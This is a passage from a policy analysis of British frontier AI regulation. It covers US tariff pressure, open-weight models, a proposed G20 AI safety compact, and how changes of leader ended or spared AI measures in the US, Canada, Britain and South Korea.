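A developer's home government can also punish a country that regulates. In February 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes and regulations discriminate against American companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the effect on Britain. The two governments' Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 was an informal memorandum on subjects such as joint AI research, nuclear energy and common AI standards. It soon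 stalled over food rules, online safety law and Britain's digital services tax. Talks had restarted by February 2026 but were still stuck on the tax and online safety. The United States has since threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

Britain's digital services tax is a useful example of a medium-sized country taxing American technology companies by itself, though paying a tax is simpler than opening a model to inspectors. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Britain has charged it since April 2020, despite tariff threats in Trump's first term. Google and Amazon passed much of the cost on to advertisers and sellers, and kept operating in Britain.

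The American threats may now be working. Kirkwood reports that Burnham's government said in August 2026 that it was willing to discuss the tax, and sees signs that the government might make concessions to avoid tariffs. A frontier law would be an obvious next target, since most of the companies it covered would be American. Ministers could answer that a compute threshold applies equally to Chinese developers, but the American administration might reject that argument because it decides for itself what counts as discrimination.

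There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened tariffs over a British frontier law in particular. When the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, it refused Britain an exemption even though Britain had no such law. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. If so, Reynolds is right that Britain's access is insecure, but avoiding legislation does little to secure it.

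### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken Byrne's reply more than closed ones do. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can switch the model off in Britain if a regulator orders it to. Published weights are a file that other people can store and run themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it quickly needs expensive hardware, but companies around the world rent it out by the hour.

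A legal restriction may do little to keep people from getting an open model. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds permission from people and companies based in the EU, but it cannot prevent them from downloading a copy that somebody else has posted. A British ban could keep an open model out of banks and hospitals, which have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect, but it would not stop criminals from getting it.

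The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and expects low cost and easy access to speed up adoption. This also complicates Reynolds's argument. If a law drove out American developers' closed models, British companies could still use Chinese open ones, so Britain would not lose AI altogether. But it might then depend more on models that AISI had not tested before release and that no authority could withdraw.

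Governments can reliably control an open model only before its developer publishes it, and the developer's own government is best placed to do so. For models from China or the United States, Britain therefore needs those governments to act, or at least the developers to cooperate.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham's government wants to negotiate first. It hopes for a G20 agreement in 2027, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, that would build on the principles Burnham gave MPs after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham told MPs that the independent experts who check developers' safety work might be based inside the developers' laboratories, according to the transcript Byrne published.

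The prime minister said the idea came partly from talks with developers, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed because "even they" were becoming worried. This supports the case for a compact, but it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's fear that the same companies would leave if Britain intervened. The companies may prefer a global rule to a British one because it would also bind their competitors.

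The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It works by consensus, so any member can in effect block an agreement. It also cannot pass binding law, so even a successful compact would be a promise between governments until their legislatures acted on it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of both the United States and China. The White House has already warned G20 members against new global rules. CSIS adds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, although this year's incidents may have begun to reverse that.

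Whether Britain needs both the United States and China to agree depends on which problem it is trying to solve. Countries that buy AI could stop developers from withholding their models by agreeing on common rules, as in the third row of the table above. Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together would be a market that no frontier developer could easily give up. But those countries could not control open weights from China or slow the race between the two powers without American and Chinese agreement. Trying to solve all these problems at the G20 could leave the buyers waiting for American and Chinese consent to rules they could adopt without it.

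The taxation of multinational companies is a discouraging precedent for waiting for international agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent and a new way to share the right to tax the largest companies. Britain and the EU enacted the minimum rate, but President Trump rejected the whole agreement in January 2025, and the new sharing rules, which were meant to replace digital services taxes, never took effect. Britain had introduced its own digital services tax in the meantime, promising to drop it once there was a global solution, and would have collected nothing from it if it had insisted on an agreement first.

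Ministers have kept a similar option for AI. Business Quarter reports that Burnham's plans would let Britain introduce protections before the international talks conclude, and the Commons committee wants domestic legislation and a global convention to proceed together. The cyber security bill already includes a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let ministers require foreign developers to test their models, so if such a duty endangers access, the government is already taking that risk.

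Parliament could reduce the risk by passing a frontier act now and delaying its most demanding duties until, say, the EU or two other large economies had adopted equivalent ones. Developers would know the duties in advance, and British negotiators could offer commitments that were already law. But other governments would then decide when Britain's duties began, and some might never act. Waiting for the compact has a similar drawback. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A G20 agreement late in 2027 would still need a bill to become binding in Britain.

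## What a change of leader does to a pending law

Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and none has introduced a bill on frontier AI. Such laws often take longer to write and pass than their backers stay in office, so many proposals have to survive at least one change of leader.

A new leader can end a measure deliberately, for example by revoking an order, but a measure often ends without any action from the leader. Most bills lapse when a parliament ends. Officials being moved to new departments stop work on old projects, and ministers and advisers take their contacts and private understandings with them when they leave. The new leader may also have other priorities. How easily a measure ends depends largely on its legal form.

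| Form of the measure | What a new leader must do to end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plans inside a department | Nothing | British work on compulsory testing |
| Bill before a legislature | Nothing if the session or term ends; otherwise withdraw it or give it no time | Canada's AI bill |
| Executive order | Sign another order | Biden's order of 2023 |
| Agency rule | Repeal it by a set procedure, or stop enforcing it | American export rule of January 2025 |
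| Public body without its own statute | Close it or cut its budget | AISI, which has survived |
| Statute | Win a vote in the legislature | South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has survived |

### Biden's reporting duty

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size.

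The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. Critics objected that Congress had not meant a 1950 law on defence supplies to support permanent oversight of software. No court ruled on this objection before the order was revoked.

The duty achieved little that outsiders can see. In January 2024 the White House said that it had used the Act to make leading developers report safety test results, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It expected no more than 15 companies to be covered and put the total work at about 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost to the whole industry would have been:

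5,000 × $100 = $500,000 a year

The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and it never published what the companies had reported. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no company had yet released a model above the threshold. The first was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later. The order also required companies to report planned training, so the government may have learned about such models early, but the reporting duty ended just as it was becoming more important.

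This is the clearest of the four cases in which a change of leader ended a measure. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and a Democratic successor would probably have kept it.

Finishing the rule would have given it only modest protection. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn recent rules by simple majorities, and in 2025 this applied to rules dating back to about August 2024. A new administration can also stop enforcing a rule while it works to repeal it. In January 2025, Biden's officials published a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. In May, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime.

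The American testing institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlived the order, although the binding reporting duty did not. Both companies wanted to keep working with the institute, and the new administration found the institute useful. California also kept the order's 10^26 threshold in its own law.

### Canada's AI bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and left ministers to define most of those systems by regulation. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. In late 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed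 amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

Critics disliked that the government had consulted few people before introducing AIDA and that the official enforcing it would have worked for the same ministry that promoted the AI industry. The Conservatives opposed it. A House of Commons committee began voting on Bill C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024, but got stuck on a proposed privacy tribunal and did not reach the part on AI.

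On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued while the Liberal party chose a new leader. Prorogation ended the session and killed every government bill that had not passed. The House can vote to revive such bills in the next session, but Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March, called an election before the House met again.

Carney won the election and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI, and that it would not bring back AIDA as it stood. Carney's government kept the 2023 voluntary code for generative AI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had set up without legislation in November 2024.

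AIDA died in the prorogation, but Carney's government could have reintroduced it and chose not to. The government did bring back Bill C-26, on the cyber security of essential services, which had been introduced two days before AIDA and died in the same prorogation. It introduced a nearly identical bill on 18 June 2025, less than a month after the new Parliament opened. Ministers had some practical reasons to treat the two bills differently. Bill C-26 had passed the Senate with an amendment and needed only one more vote in the House, whereas AIDA still needed to be largely rewritten.

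AIDA would probably have failed even if Trudeau had stayed. The next election was due by 20 October 2025, and a Canadian campaign lasts at least 37 days, so Parliament would have had to dissolve by mid-September. Bill C-26 had spent nearly six months in the Senate. At that pace, AIDA would have been there until late September even if the House had finished with it by the end of March, which was most unlikely. Trudeau also led a minority government, and by the end of 2024 the main opposition parties had all said they would vote to bring it down.

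### Britain's testing plans and the end of DSIT

Starmer's government got less far with compulsory pre-release testing than Canada's did with AIDA. The *Guardian* reported on 18 September 2026 that officials had been working on such a requirement, but that the work lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister. Burnham abolished the department responsible, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), after taking office in July.

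If the report is right, the work stopped before Burnham had the power to end it. A change of leader can damage a pending law well before the change happens, because a leader who is expected to go has little power to settle disputes between ministers, and officials have little reason to finish a policy that a successor may not want.

The ministers who had led the department under Starmer also left. Young (2026), in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, reported the technology secretary's departure on 20 July. Burnham also sacked her predecessor Peter Kyle, who had planned the original short bill and had since become business secretary. But Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, stayed and took on a larger role. The loss of ministers' knowledge is therefore at most a partial explanation for the lack of a bill.

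Burnham split DSIT's work among several departments. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Three ministers described most of the other transfers in a letter in September.

| Responsibility | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in the civil service | Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
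| AI investment, growth and infrastructure | Business department |
| Cyber security, online safety and digital government | Culture department |
| AI Economics Institute | Prime minister's office and the Treasury |

Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that nearly two months after the shake-up was announced, ministers had still not allocated a "small number of policy areas", and that some staff did not know where they would work. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that a consultant who works closely with the government said in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

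The reorganisation came at an unlucky time, with the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September. There is no evidence that the reorganisation caused AISI to lose access to that model, but it can't have helped ministers respond.

Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the change a mistake. Writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, she notes that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023. It could also consider AI together with digital government and other technologies, whereas the AI minister now answers to two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service.

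DSIT had its own faults, however. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the same institute, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among them. The department had also not produced a frontier bill in two years under Starmer, so it was probably not about to deliver one when Burnham abolished it.

The new arrangement may help a bill in one respect, because AISI and AI strategy are now close to the prime minister, who can overrule other departments. Burnham let Narayan attend Cabinet, but not as a full cabinet minister. Narayan presented this in his October speech as proof that Britain takes AI seriously, but according to Khan, Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI. On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs (Prime Minister's Office). British governments use such committees to decide whether to introduce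 a bill, so this one could resolve the disagreements that held up earlier plans.

The policy on legislation had not changed by the following weekend, when Jonathan Reynolds ruled out a law on frontier AI. Reynolds runs the department that attracts AI investment, so he has a reason to listen to developers' objections. Under the old arrangement, one secretary of state had to weigh investment against safety, which also delayed legislation.

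A frontier AI bill could have survived Burnham's arrival if Starmer's ministers had introduced one. Burnham replaced Starmer without an election, Parliament's session continued, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill carried on in the House of Lords. To stop a frontier AI bill, Burnham would have had to drop it publicly. Ending unpublished plans did him no political harm, and most people outside the government did not know about them.

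AISI is the best British example of a policy that has lasted without a statute. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, set it up in 2023. Starmer renamed it, Burnham moved it, and neither reduced its role. Burnham gave Sunak credit for it at the November hearing, according to the transcript Byrne published. The latest Budget provided £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI is useful to ministers and imposes no duties on anyone, so it has made few enemies, whereas a compulsory testing regime would make more.

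### South Korea's vote during a crisis

South Korea's change of leader was much more dramatic, and it happened while the AI Basic Act was pending. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and within hours the National Assembly voted to lift it. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon, which suspended his powers and made Prime Minister Han Duck-soo acting president. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The next day it impeached Han as well, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over.

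None of this closed the Assembly, which a South Korean president cannot dissolve. The Assembly's science and technology committee had approved the bill on 26 November, a week before martial law, so what remained was mostly procedure. The president can veto a bill, however, and so can an acting president. Han had vetoed six bills on 19 December. To override a veto, supporters need two-thirds of the members present. If the same 264 members had voted again, the AI Basic Act would have needed:

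264 × 2/3 = 176 votes

It had 260. A veto would have been pointless as well as unpopular with the president's own party.

The Assembly passed another bill about AI on the same day, and it makes a useful comparison. This bill stripped AI-based digital textbooks, a favourite project of Yoon's government, of their official status as textbooks. It passed by 178 votes to 93, with five abstentions, mostly along party lines. The same calculation gives:

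276 × 2/3 = 184 votes

Choi vetoed the bill on 21 January 2025, the day the government promulgated the AI Basic Act, and the Assembly fell six votes short of overriding him.

Lee Jae-myung won South Korea's presidential election in June 2025. He had led the main opposition party when it voted for the AI Basic Act, so he had little reason to undo it. However, his government added the grace period on fines.

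### Why the South Korean law survived

The South Korean measure differed from the other three in several ways at once.

| Measure | Stage when the leader changed | Support from the main rival party | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | In force | No | Low |
| Canada's AIDA | Stuck in committee | No | Potentially high |
| British compulsory testing | Unpublished plans | Untested | Unknown |
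| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Through its main committee | Yes | Low |

Low cost to industry may have helped the South Korean bill, but it is not enough to ensure that a rule survives a change of leader. Biden's reporting requirement also cost companies little, and Trump revoked it.

The stage a measure has reached explains more about whether it survives a change of leader, but only among measures of the same kind. AIDA and the British plans were both far from becoming law. Biden's duty was already in force, yet it was the easiest of the four to remove because he had created it without Congress. His officials chose a faster but less permanent route, and they probably had no better option, since a bill would have needed Republican votes.

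Of the factors that may help a pending law survive a change of leader, cross-party support has the strongest evidence. South Korea's AI Basic Act and its textbook bill went through the same Assembly, during the same crisis and under the same acting presidents. The AI Basic Act, which both parties supported, became law, but the contested textbook bill did not. The comparison is imperfect because the textbook bill went against a government project, while the AI Basic Act supported a government aim. Cross-party support also protects a law after it passes, because the next government may well come from the other party.

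Support from ordinary legislators does less to advance a bill where ministers control the timetable. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Its November report proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, but Britain still had no bill.

### New leaders who start laws

A change of leader can also put a law on the agenda. In Britain, Sunak had preferred to wait, but the government that replaced his in 2024 promised binding rules. Burnham's ministers tabled the AI clause in the cyber security bill three months after he took office, while Starmer's had not done so in the eight months they had the bill in Parliament. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act without penalties under Shigeru Ishiba, and a later government proposed them in November 2026. South Korea's textbook bill passed again in August 2025, two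 months after Lee's election, and this time it became law.

New leaders have some advantages in starting legislation. They don't have to defend their predecessors' delays, and they can use their early popularity to attempt something difficult. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will have similar advantages, though Trump will still be able to veto their bills.

The British and Japanese examples do not show how much the change of leader mattered, however. Both governments acted after the AI incidents of 2026, and their predecessors might have done the same. Burnham's early priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, according to Ball, and his interest in AI safety grew with the incidents.

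### How little four cases can prove

Suppose that cross-party support made no difference, and that luck alone decided which one of the four measures survived. The survivor would still have been the only measure with clear cross-party support in one case out of four:

1 ÷ 4 = 25 per cent

That is far too likely to rule out coincidence. With six measures, three supported by both parties and three not, support would match survival perfectly by luck only one time in 20. Even then, supported measures might survive for some other reason, such as being weak.

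The four countries also differ in almost every other relevant way, including their constitutions and how many frontier developers they have. In Canada and Britain the change of leader was probably not decisive, because AIDA was running out of time and the British work had reportedly lapsed before Burnham became leader. The United States is therefore the only fairly clear case of a new leader ending a measure that would otherwise have continued.

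A proper test would also need measures that faced no change of leader, and several of those failed too. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in his sixth year as California's governor. Anthony Albanese's government dropped Australia's mandatory guardrails seven months after voters re-elected it. The European Commission both proposed and withdrew its AI liability directive under President Ursula von der Leyen.
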